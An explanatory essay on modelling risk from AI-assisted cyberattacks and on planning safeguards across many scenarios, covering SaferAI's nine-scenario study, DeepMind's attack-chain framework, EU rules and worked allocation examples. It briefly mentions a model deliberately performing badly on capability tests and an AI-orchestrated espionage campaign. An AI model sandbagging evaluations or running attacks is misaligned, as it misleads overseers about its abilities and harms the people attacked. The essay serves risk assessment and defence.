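If AI doubles the success rate at the hardest step to 40%, the expected damage doubles to $200 million. If AI also attracts 50 more groups and lets every group make 12 attempts, the expected damage rises to $300 million. A test of the hardest step alone would miss a third of that total.

AI can't add much to a step that attackers nearly always complete. Raising a success rate from 85% to 100% increases the chance of overall success by less than a fifth, so the researchers didn't ask how AI would affect steps that started at 85% or above.

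The researchers first estimated every quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press. An expert reviewed each of the nine baselines. To test the review, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that an expert would catch a glaring mistake, but it doesn't show that the other nine figures were accurate, because the reviewer worked from the researchers' own numbers and may have anchored on them.

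The estimates with AI assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, even if its developer has tried to prevent misuse. They also assume that defenders don't improve their systems in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Like Righetti's model, SaferAI's leaves out displacement.

### Linking test scores to attacks

There is little direct evidence on how much more often criminals succeed with AI, so the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI models. Cybench contains 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws, which a model has to find, exploit or repair. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark.

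They then asked cybersecurity experts to imagine an attacker whose AI could reliably do one of these tasks and everything easier, but nothing harder. For each quantity in the scenario, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered again.

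Collecting these estimates is slow. A scenario with 10 quantities and five levels of AI ability requires 50 from each expert in each round, spread over weeks or months. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts and recruited nine, who worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses.

The researchers used simulated experts to cover all nine scenarios. They gave an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five invented cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each of them would. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The results in the table above therefore come mainly from an AI model's judgement of how useful AI models are to attackers.

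Some of the links between tests and attacks are also weak. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, yet phishing shows the largest proportional increase of the nine. The simulated experts therefore had to infer how well a model would write a convincing message from how well it solved hacking puzzles and found software flaws. Their conclusion may still be right, since language models are good at writing, but a change in either benchmark score is poor evidence of a change in phishing.

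### Results for the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues compared three levels of AI assistance: none, the best models available in October 2025, and a hypothetical system that can do every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The best models of October 2025 had solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. That level is now a year old, so the estimates for it don't describe what attackers can use today.

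Expected damage was significantly higher even than this with the hypothetical system. The researchers did not find that AI consistently helped weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across the scenarios, though the number of attempts was never the biggest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract police attention and require more equipment.

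For espionage and for ransomware against large businesses, expected damage fell when attackers used the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. That could happen, but skilled attackers can stop using a tool that makes them less effective.

Part of the fall came from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the researchers calculated the average from a lower limit *a*, a most likely value *m* and an upper limit *b*:

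Average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a most likely value of $1 million, a lower limit of $0.5 million and an upper limit of $20 million, giving an average of $4.1 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI would raise the most likely value to $1.5 million, with limits of $1 million and $3 million. The average drops to $1.7 million, although the expert thinks the typical attack has become worse. The researchers noticed that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

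Some scenarios came in pairs, one with a small target and one with a large target, to show whether AI helps attackers take on bigger victims. For ransomware, AI increased the number of attackers and successful attacks mainly against small businesses. For sabotage, the more capable AI drew more attackers towards large sites, but successful attacks rose less there than at small sites. A single scenario for ransomware or sabotage would have hidden these differences, which matter to a government deciding whom to help.

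### Where human and simulated experts disagreed

Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario for small businesses. Their probabilities for the individual steps differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower.

Multiplying these three quantities makes the disagreement much larger. If the simulated experts put each at half the human figure, their estimate of expected damage is an eighth of the human experts' estimate. If they put each 70% lower, it is about 37 times smaller. In the actual results, the two groups' implied increases in expected damage could differ by more than a factor of ten.

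No record of real attacks shows which group was more accurate. The human estimates had such a long upper tail that their average lay above the middle half of the results. One human expert, who apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The simulated experts sometimes made a different mistake, estimating that a more capable AI would help attackers less.

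Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and suggest that the results are more useful for comparisons. But if the simulated experts underestimate some scenarios more than others, the comparisons will be wrong too. The researchers could check this for only one scenario, because human experts had not estimated the others.

### Nine results without a total

The researchers use "total risk" to mean the expected annual damage from one scenario, and they didn't add the nine scenarios together. They looked for scenarios covering "a good proportion of common and impactful attack types", but didn't estimate what proportion of the overall risk those scenarios covered. Defining a scenario more narrowly made the experts' answers more credible, but it also meant that the scenario covered less of the overall risk. Murray and colleagues would have liked an overall figure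 that decision-makers could compare with the risk they were willing to accept, but left this for future research.

The nine scenarios are closer to a weighted set of pathways than to a single planning scenario. Each has an estimated frequency and an estimated harm, and all the harms are in the same unit, so the scenarios' risks would be easy to add up. But the sum could count some damage twice, because the damage from stolen login details comes partly from ransomware attacks by the people who buy them. It would also leave out an unknown share of the total risk.

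That unknown share affects how a regulator could use the results. Suppose a regulator won't accept more than $1 billion a year of extra damage from a class of attacks. If one scenario represents 20% of that class, the limit for the scenario is $200 million a year. If it represents 5%, the limit is $50 million. A model that adds $100 million a year of damage in that scenario would be under the first limit but over the second, even if everyone agreed on the $100 million estimate.

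Proportional increases don't show total damage, because a large increase from a low base may add little, as in the comparison of novices and trained attackers. The researchers published estimates of annual damage for each scenario as well as the ratios, but someone who saw only that phishing had the largest proportional increase might give it too much priority.

### Looking for the expensive steps

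Google DeepMind's researchers had taken a different approach earlier in 2025. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* starts with a "basket" of representative attack chains, each a sequence of stages from choosing a victim to causing harm. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded instances of attackers using AI or trying to.

Murray and colleagues then asked experts how many resources each stage had taken in historical attacks. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack. The last task was to work out how much AI could reduce the resources needed for the bottlenecks.

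Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 40 hours on one stage and 5 on another. An AI model that halves the time for the longer stage saves 20 hours, while one that fully automates the shorter stage saves only 5. A group with 1,000 hours a year could use the first model to carry out 12.5 attacks instead of 10. In SaferAI's formula, this saving would appear as more attempts per attacker.

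Cost is a natural measure for attackers who run a business, because a cheaper attack is worth trying more often and against less profitable victims. It is less natural for spies with large budgets, who may care more about whether the operation works. Murray and colleagues chose probability because costs combine money, time and knowledge, which are hard to put on one scale. They consider the two approaches complementary.

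Like the event tree for nuclear plants, the Google DeepMind framework can show defenders which stages of an attack to concentrate on without an estimate of how often the attack happens. But to choose between stages in different attack chains, defenders need to know how common and how damaging each attack is.

### Recorded misuse as a check on the weights

Counting how often each kind of misuse appears in Google's records seems to offer a way to set these weights. The records came from the company's threat intelligence staff and from Mandiant, its security firm. They are more reassuring than a list experts thought up, but they contain only what those teams noticed.

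Some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked because the attacker demands money, whereas spies try to stay hidden. Suppose there are 1,000 ransomware attacks and 100 espionage operations, and investigators learn of half the ransomware attacks and a twentieth of the espionage operations. They will record 500 ransomware attacks and 5 espionage operations, so ransomware will look a hundred times as common as espionage when it is actually ten times as common.

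Public databases of software weaknesses typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, and sources often give very different figures for the damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of 22 experts at a workshop on these methods. Many collections of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that these collections may contain the incidents that got the most publicity, which are not necessarily the most likely or the most severe.

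SaferAI started from the same list of attack types as Google DeepMind, so its choice of scenarios isn't an independent check on Google DeepMind's choice. If Google's records missed a kind of attack, both teams could have left it out.

Individual cases can still show that a list has a gap or that a judgement needs another look. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. SaferAI's list already included espionage, so the case supports its choice of scenarios, but it fits less well with the estimate that AI of that period would reduce the damage from espionage. Murray and colleagues themselves cited the disclosure as a sign that AI was already increasing the risk of cyberattacks.

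These claims don't strictly contradict each other. An AI-run campaign may do no more damage than the same spies would have done without AI, and SaferAI's scenario describes only the most capable state operations. One case can't show the average effect on all spies. But together with the problem of the narrow ranges, this case is a good reason not to give espionage a low priority because of SaferAI's result.

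The disclosure is even weaker evidence of how common such campaigns are. An AI company can look for misuse of its own models, but a state that runs its own model will not appear in the company's records. If companies publish more espionage cases in future, espionage may have increased, or the companies may have become better at finding it.

A better test would be to make a prediction before the data arrive. One of SaferAI's ransomware models implies that once AI can complete every BountyBench task, each criminal group will make substantially more attacks in which it both steals and locks up data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough that companies tracking cybercrime would notice it. The absence of an increase would count against the model, but if one appears, other changes in crime or policing might be responsible, and attackers who don't use AI will become harder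 to find for comparison.

### What the EU expects of AI companies

European rules have given companies a practical reason to work on these problems. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The Code is voluntary, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Companies that sign the Code have to model how systemic risks could lead to harm and estimate how large those risks are. The risks it treats as systemic are those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

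The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term and that specialists don't agree on what would qualify. A company could argue that SaferAI's method does, but supporters of several other methods could argue the same for theirs.

Ziosi and colleagues explain that the Code also lets companies choose how to report their estimate, in words or numbers. They can use a score (one of the Code's examples is "moderate"), a matrix of likelihood and impact, a probability distribution or another suitable format. The estimate therefore doesn't have to be a weighted set of pathways, and readers may not be able to tell from it whether a company considered one scenario or many.

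The Code requires a company to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that attackers might get around. SaferAI's results suggest that the margin may need to be large. If two panels can differ by more than a factor of ten on one scenario, a 20% margin gives little protection against choosing the wrong panel.

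### When the scenarios interact

Analysts who list scenarios also assume that each can be estimated separately. Ziosi and colleagues argue that a risk from advanced AI may involve "a family of interacting scenarios" rather than a single dominant one. They leave open how a company should express such a family in one or more measures of risk.

Modelling routes to AI-assisted cyberattack separately can underestimate their combined damage. Suppose ransomware attacks using stolen login details do $100 million of damage a year. AI could double the supply of usable details, or it could double the share of break-ins that end in a successful ransom. Either change alone would add $100 million, so an analyst who models them in separate scenarios and adds the increases will predict total damage of $300 million. If both happen, the effects multiply and the total is $400 million.

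The researchers at SaferAI suggest linking such scenarios, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with another that Jackson had helped develop, in which analysts draw one network of causes for a whole class of attacks. The network includes attackers' abilities and defenders' countermeasures, and analysts use it to estimate the chance that the risk will cross a set limit. Murray, who helped develop SaferAI's approach, is also a co-author of the comparison.

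A network can represent more of the interactions, but someone has to estimate their strength. Five quantities have 10 possible pairwise correlations, and ten have 45. SaferAI's nine scenarios have four main quantities each, which makes 36 quantities and 630 pairs. Experts who need weeks for one scenario can't estimate that many. A standard network also can't represent a loop, such as attackers adapting to a new defence and defenders then responding.

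Analysts could start with the few links that affect every scenario. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that underestimate what a model can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately performed badly. SaferAI uses the same two benchmarks for all nine scenarios, so a mistake of this kind would make every estimate too low. Adding more scenarios based on those benchmarks would not average out the error.

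## When planning against one scenario misdirects safeguards

In two of the seven cases, a public inquiry established that planning around one estimate or scenario had left serious gaps. The evidence from the other five is weaker.

| Case | Scenario or weights | Who chose them | Safeguards that followed | Evidence of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | One estimate, that Egypt would not attack without more air power | Israeli Military Intelligence | Defences that relied on early warning and a call-up of reserves | Documented by an inquiry |
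| American nuclear plants | One attacker profile | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Guards, barriers and mock attacks | Documented that cost influenced the profile; alleged that plants are underprotected |
| British pandemic planning | One severe influenza pandemic and one small outbreak of a new disease | Health department and Cabinet Office | Plans to cope with influenza deaths, but no testing and tracing system that could expand | Documented by an inquiry |
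| American biodefence | One severe attack for each agent, and separate weights for 28 agents | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Medicines for the severe attacks; little known use of the weights | Alleged; reviewers showed how the weights could mislead, not that they had |
| AI developers' thresholds | A few short scenarios, with most attention on a novice with a virus | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Classifiers, access controls and security | Alleged by outside critics |
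| AI-assisted epidemics | Probabilities for one pathway | Luca Righetti | None reported | None shown, though other pathways are missing |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Estimates for nine scenarios | SaferAI | None reported | None shown, though espionage may look less urgent than it is |

Both inquiries followed a disaster that exposed flaws in the plans. No comparable event has tested the American medicine stockpile or the AI companies' thresholds, so the lack of documented distortion in those cases is not very reassuring. The lack of distortion from the weighted assessments is also only weak evidence in their favor, because they have little effect on spending.

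Neither inquiry could calculate how much harm a better-balanced plan would have prevented, but the three pathways in the opening example are simple enough to allow that calculation.

### Dividing three units of safeguard

Pathway A, the most likely, has an expected loss of 1 a year. B has 4, and C, the worst case, has 5. Suppose a planner can afford three units of safeguard, and each unit halves the remaining loss on one pathway. If all three go to A, its loss falls to an eighth and the other two stay the same:

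1/8 + 4 + 5 = 9.125

The table compares this plan with five others. The second column of results applies if the analysts have overestimated C, and the third applies if attackers respond to the defences.

| Units on A, B and C | Yearly loss if the estimates are right | Yearly loss if C is a tenth as likely | Damage per attempt if the attacker chooses last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 9.125 | 4.625 | 5 |
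| 0, 3, 0 | 6.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 5.625 | 5.063 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 4.25 | 3.125 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

A planner who protects only against the most likely attack removes less than 9% of the expected loss. Planning only for the worst case removes 44%, and spreading the units evenly removes half. The best plan, with two units on C and one on B, removes 57.5%. The planner finds it by putting each unit where it removes the most expected loss. The first removes 2.5 on C, the second 2 on B, and the third another 1.25 on C. A first unit on A would remove only 0.5, so A ties for the best choice only at the sixth unit.

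The even spread beats both single-scenario plans without using probabilities. Moving from A alone to an even spread saves 4.125 a year, while moving from there to the best plan saves only another 0.75. In this example, including B and C on the list helps much more than weighting them correctly. An even spread would do worse on a long list of mostly trivial pathways, because those would get most of the money.

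These results assume that each extra unit on a pathway achieves less than the one before. Some safeguards, such as a fence, only work when they are complete. If three units together eliminated the loss on a pathway, but one or two did nothing, putting all three on C would leave a loss of 5 and spreading them would leave 10. The planner should then put all three units on one pathway, though the weights still matter for choosing C over A.

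### When the weights are wrong

If C's true probability is a tenth of the estimate, its expected loss is 0.5. The plan that looked best under the estimated weights then leaves a loss of 3.125, while the even spread, which ignores the weights, leaves 2.75. The two plans leave equal losses when C's true probability is 40% of the estimate. Larger errors are not unusual even in estimates of flood risk.

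Protecting only against A would not be justified however much the analysts had overestimated C. Even if C were impossible, putting all three units on A would leave a loss of 4.125, compared with 3 for putting two on C and one on B. Planning for A alone would be better than that split only if the analysts had underestimated A by a factor of more than about six and a half. For a planner with only one scenario, the worst case, C, is a riskier choice. If C is less than a fifth as likely as the analysts think, planning for C alone is worse than planning for A alone.

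The planner can also use the weights to decide which estimates are worth improving. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision. Two units on C and one on B remains the best plan until A's expected loss exceeds 2.5, so paying for a better estimate of A is a waste unless the planner thinks the true figure could be more than two and a half times the current one. If C's expected loss is below 4 instead of 5, the planner should move a unit from C to B. A study of C is therefore more likely to change the plan, although a slightly wrong choice adds little expected loss, since the two plans differ by only 0.25 a year at the current estimates.

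### When the attacker chooses last

So far, the attackers have not responded to the planner's safeguards. Now let 1, 4 and 5 stand for the expected damage from each *attempt*, and suppose that the attacker sees the safeguards and picks the most damaging pathway left. With no safeguards, the attacker chooses C, and the expected damage is 5. Putting three units of safeguards on C reduces its expected damage to 0.625, but the attacker switches to B, so the expected damage falls only from 5 to 4. With two units on C and one on B, the attacker still chooses B, but the expected damage falls to 2.

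Three units of defence on A achieve nothing, because the attacker was going to choose C anyway. This is the clearest way that planning for the most likely scenario can mislead. Even if A has been the most common attack for years, an attacker who is free to choose can avoid the defences against it by taking another pathway.

Planning against the worst case alone is sometimes right for this kind of attacker. Suppose an attempt at A, B or C would do 10, 200 or 1,000 units of damage. With three units of safeguards on C, the attacker's most damaging option would be B, at 200. Moving one of those safeguards to B would make C the most damaging option, at 250. When one pathway is much more damaging than the others, the planner should concentrate on it and accept that attackers may switch to something less harmful.

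Attackers can also choose when to strike. Brown and Cox describe one who waits until the chance of success is high enough. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success on nine days out of ten and a 60% chance on the tenth, perhaps because of staff shortages. An analyst who used the average of 15% would underestimate a patient attacker's chances by a factor of four. The design basis threat handles this better than an average because it applies every day.

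Letting attackers learn more can sometimes help the defender. In Brown and Cox's example of the two ports, attackers who don't know whether an attack will work always try one. If they could find out for certain, there would be a 28% chance that they would learn neither attack would work and give up. Brown and Cox suggest that governments might deter attacks by revealing credible information about their research and defences. That works only if the information shows attackers that their plans would fail, and it could instead direct them to a pathway the defender has missed.

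### A step that every pathway shares

Some safeguards work on several pathways at once, so planners can choose them without knowing which attack is coming. Suppose A, B and C all depend on the same step, such as moving money or getting past a border, and one unit of safeguard at that step cuts the damage from all three by 60%. A planner who considers only A will prefer this unit, because a unit on A alone cuts A's damage by 50%. A planner with the full table will prefer it too, because it saves 6 a year and the best alternative saves 2.5.

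The attacker who chooses last can't escape this safeguard by switching among the three pathways. With one unit on the shared step, the most damaging choice is C, at 2. The best use of three separate units limits damage to the same level. The attacker may still find a fourth pathway that avoids the step.

The two planners disagree when the shared safeguard is weaker. If all the safeguards cost the same, the planner with the table will buy the shared one first if it cuts losses by more than 25%, while the planner who considers only A will do so only if it cuts them by more than 50%. At 30%, the planner who considers only A will reject it, even though it would save 3 a year across the whole list, more than any alternative. Someone working from one scenario will therefore tend to undervalue general safeguards, though not the best of them.

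Measures that work across scenarios are easier to find for responding to an attack than for preventing one. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) examined 36 capabilities that DHS wanted police, fire and medical services to have between them. Thirty of these, including search and rescue, were useful for both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters. All the prevention capabilities were specific to terrorism, because nobody can prevent a natural disaster such as a hurricane. The report compared attacks with disasters, so it doesn't show how far the same prevention measures work against different kinds of attack.

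Brown and Cox favour resilience, the ability of a system such as a power grid to keep working or recover quickly. They argue for judging an attack on an electrical substation by whether it causes a blackout. If engineers can reroute the power, they don't need to know whether a bomb, a storm or a faulty switch did the damage. Resilience is less useful against attacks that mainly kill people, because restoring a system doesn't reverse the deaths.

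### A small set of scenarios

When pathways have too little in common for one safeguard to cover them all, a planner can still prepare for several scenarios without estimating their probabilities. DHS did this with the National Planning Scenarios, which the White House's Homeland Security Council developed. The 15 scenarios were 12 terrorist attacks, an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

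DHS listed every task that these events would require, more than 1,600 in all, and grouped about 300 critical ones into the 36 capabilities that GAO examined. For example, immunising people in an influenza pandemic became part of a general capability to give preventive treatment to a whole population. The final list depended more on the tasks the scenarios shared than on the scenarios themselves.

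*National Planning Scenarios* (2006) describes the aim as finding the fewest credible scenarios that would establish the range of responses the country needed. It acknowledges that this "inevitably" left out other hazards, and lets agencies add their own. It also gives a reason for sharing a set of scenarios. If two agencies rehearse the same kind of attack but assume very different casualty numbers, they will reach different conclusions about what they need.

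DHS and the Homeland Security Council did not rank the scenarios by risk. GAO reported that some state and local officials and outside experts questioned whether all 15 were plausible and why 12 were terrorist attacks. The set left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. According to DHS, the council excluded an event if the country already had well-tested ways of responding to it, or if the response to another scenario would include everything it required.

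Each additional safeguard should go where it reduces the loss most, which may not be where the loss is greatest. Another exercise for a familiar flood may achieve little, while twelve of the emergency departments that GAO interviewed named radiological and biological attacks among the events they were least prepared for. But someone still has to judge how much each extra exercise or piece of equipment would achieve, and an unranked list doesn't record that judgement.

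An unranked list can also lead planners to treat the number of scenarios about a threat as a measure of its importance. An agency that divided its budget equally among the 15 scenarios would spend 80% of it on terrorism, whatever the risks were. American grants did favour preparing for terrorism, and local officials complained. But the scenarios may not have been the cause, because Congress and the president had already told DHS to especially emphasise terrorism.

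Adding a scenario helps only if it covers something that matters. Adding A to a plan for C and moving one unit to A leaves a loss of 5.75, slightly worse than the 5.625 from planning for C alone. Adding B instead reduces the loss to 4.25.

President Obama replaced the policy behind the 15 scenarios in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*. The new policy still aimed to build general capabilities but relied less on planning scenarios. Officials also carried out a *Strategic National Risk Assessment* to support it.

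### Planning for capabilities

DHS borrowed its method from the American military, where analysts call it capabilities-based planning. Paul Davis, a RAND analyst writing for the US Department of Defense in the early 2000s, defined it in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices.

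For nearly four decades, the department had based its forces on one or two "point scenarios", which specified the enemy, the amount of warning and many other details. Davis called this a trick that had served reasonably well. The Soviet Union was a large and varied opponent on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so forces able to fight it could do many other things too. This is like protection against pathway C also covering much of A and B.

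This approach stopped working when the Soviet threat disappeared. In the 1990s, planners instead used simultaneous wars against Iraq and North Korea to help them plan the size of the armed forces, and assumed that both enemies were stronger than seemed likely. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, industry's objections about cost may have led planners to assume a weaker attacker. When a single scenario determines a budget, people with a stake in the budget have a reason to change the scenario.

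Davis wanted planners to start with a long list of possible conflicts, identify the missions that recur, and break each mission into the parts that must all succeed. They would then test possible forces under many conditions. One of his examples is stopping an invading army from the air within 100 kilometres. If reinforcements are ignored, his main variables give roughly this distance:

Distance = speed × (delay + vehicles ÷ (aircraft × kills per aircraft per day))

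The speed is the invaders' daily advance, the delay is the number of days needed to deal with their air defences, and the vehicles are those that must be destroyed to stop them. Take an army that advances 35 kilometres a day and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles. With a one-day delay and 200 aircraft that each destroy four vehicles a day, the distance is:

35 × (1 + 1,000 ÷ 800) = 79 kilometres

The force passes the test in this scenario. If the army moves twice as fast, it advances 158 kilometres. If the delay is five days, it advances 219 kilometres, and even doubling the number of aircraft would only reduce that to 197. A planner who tested only the first scenario would think the force was good enough and would miss how much depends on dealing with air defences quickly.

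Davis would have kept threats and scenarios, because he accepted that planners need concrete situations to work out details and think creatively about problems. He objected to "a fixation on particular enemies, particular wars, and particular assumptions about those wars". The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise identifies reliance on individual scenarios, more than the use of threats, as the main fault of the older analysis. *Building a Contingency Menu* applies the same reasoning to homeland security and recommends combining threats and scenarios because terrorists adapt and rely on surprise.

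Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* likewise favours a mixture, and lists events that planners failed to foresee, from the Gulf War to the insurgency in Iraq. The list is good evidence against trusting one forecast, but weaker evidence for capabilities-based planning, because it doesn't show that planners using that method would have bought the right forces for those wars.

Planners use weights again when a limited budget forces them to choose among options. Davis illustrated this final choice with an invented scorecard that gave a third of the weight to one class of conflict, a sixth to another, and the remaining half to managing the forces and to deterring enemies or reassuring allies. He then divided each option's score by its cost. A $50 million package of small bombs scored 6.2 and came first, well ahead of a $2 billion communications package that scored 7. The weights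 combine priorities with beliefs about which wars are likely, and a reader can't separate the two. Davis thought that no rigorous method could make such choices and that leaders would have to use their judgement.

The method was harder to apply outside the armed forces. *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* traces some of the difficulty to differences between the homeland security and defence communities. One difference is who has authority over resources. The Congressional Research Service points out that a president can't direct the resources of state and local governments or private companies, and they own much of what an emergency plan needs.

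### Testing plans against many futures

Robust decision making starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts calculate how the plan would perform in a wide range of plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They can then change the plan and test it again. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016), a RAND study, applied this method to the mix of munitions that the American military should buy. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

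Two futures are enough to try the method on the three pathways. In the first, the estimate for C is right, and in the second, C is a tenth as likely. The lowest possible losses are 4.25 in the first future and 2 in the second. Putting two units on C and one on B achieves the lowest loss in the first future but exceeds it by 1.125 in the second. Putting two units on B and one on C is not the best plan in either future, but its loss is only 0.25 above the lowest possible in each. A planner who can't decide between the two estimates has a good reason to choose this second plan.

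That choice depends on how the planner defines robustness. Brown and Cox's rule minimises the greatest expected loss, so it selects two units on C and one on B, where that loss is 4.25, over the alternative, where it is 4.5. This limits the damage in the worst future, whereas the first rule is meant to limit regret about the choice. A government that could absorb a loss of 4.25 but not 4.5 should use Brown and Cox's rule.

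The result also depends on which futures the analysts include. If they add one in which C is twice as likely as estimated, the plan that puts two units on B and one on C leaves a loss of 7, compared with 5.5 for the plan that favours C. The plan that favours C then has the smaller maximum regret. Analysts using this method don't have to agree on one probability for C, but they still have to decide which probabilities are plausible.

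Lempert and colleagues also look for adaptive strategies, which change as the planner learns more. A planner could put one unit on B and one on C, and hold the third in reserve until better intelligence about C arrives. If the estimate for C proves right, the third unit goes to C and the loss falls to 4.25. If C is only a tenth as likely as estimated, the unit goes to B and the loss falls to 2.25.

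However, waiting increases losses in the meantime. If the estimate is right, the loss is 5.5 a year while the third unit is unused, compared with 4.5 if the planner had immediately put two units on B and one on C. A one-year wait therefore adds 1 to the loss and later saves 0.25 a year, so the savings take four years to offset the added loss. If C is a tenth as likely, the wait also adds 1 but saves nothing. If safeguards can be moved, it would be better to put two units on B and one on C at once, and move one from B to C if the intelligence supports doing so.
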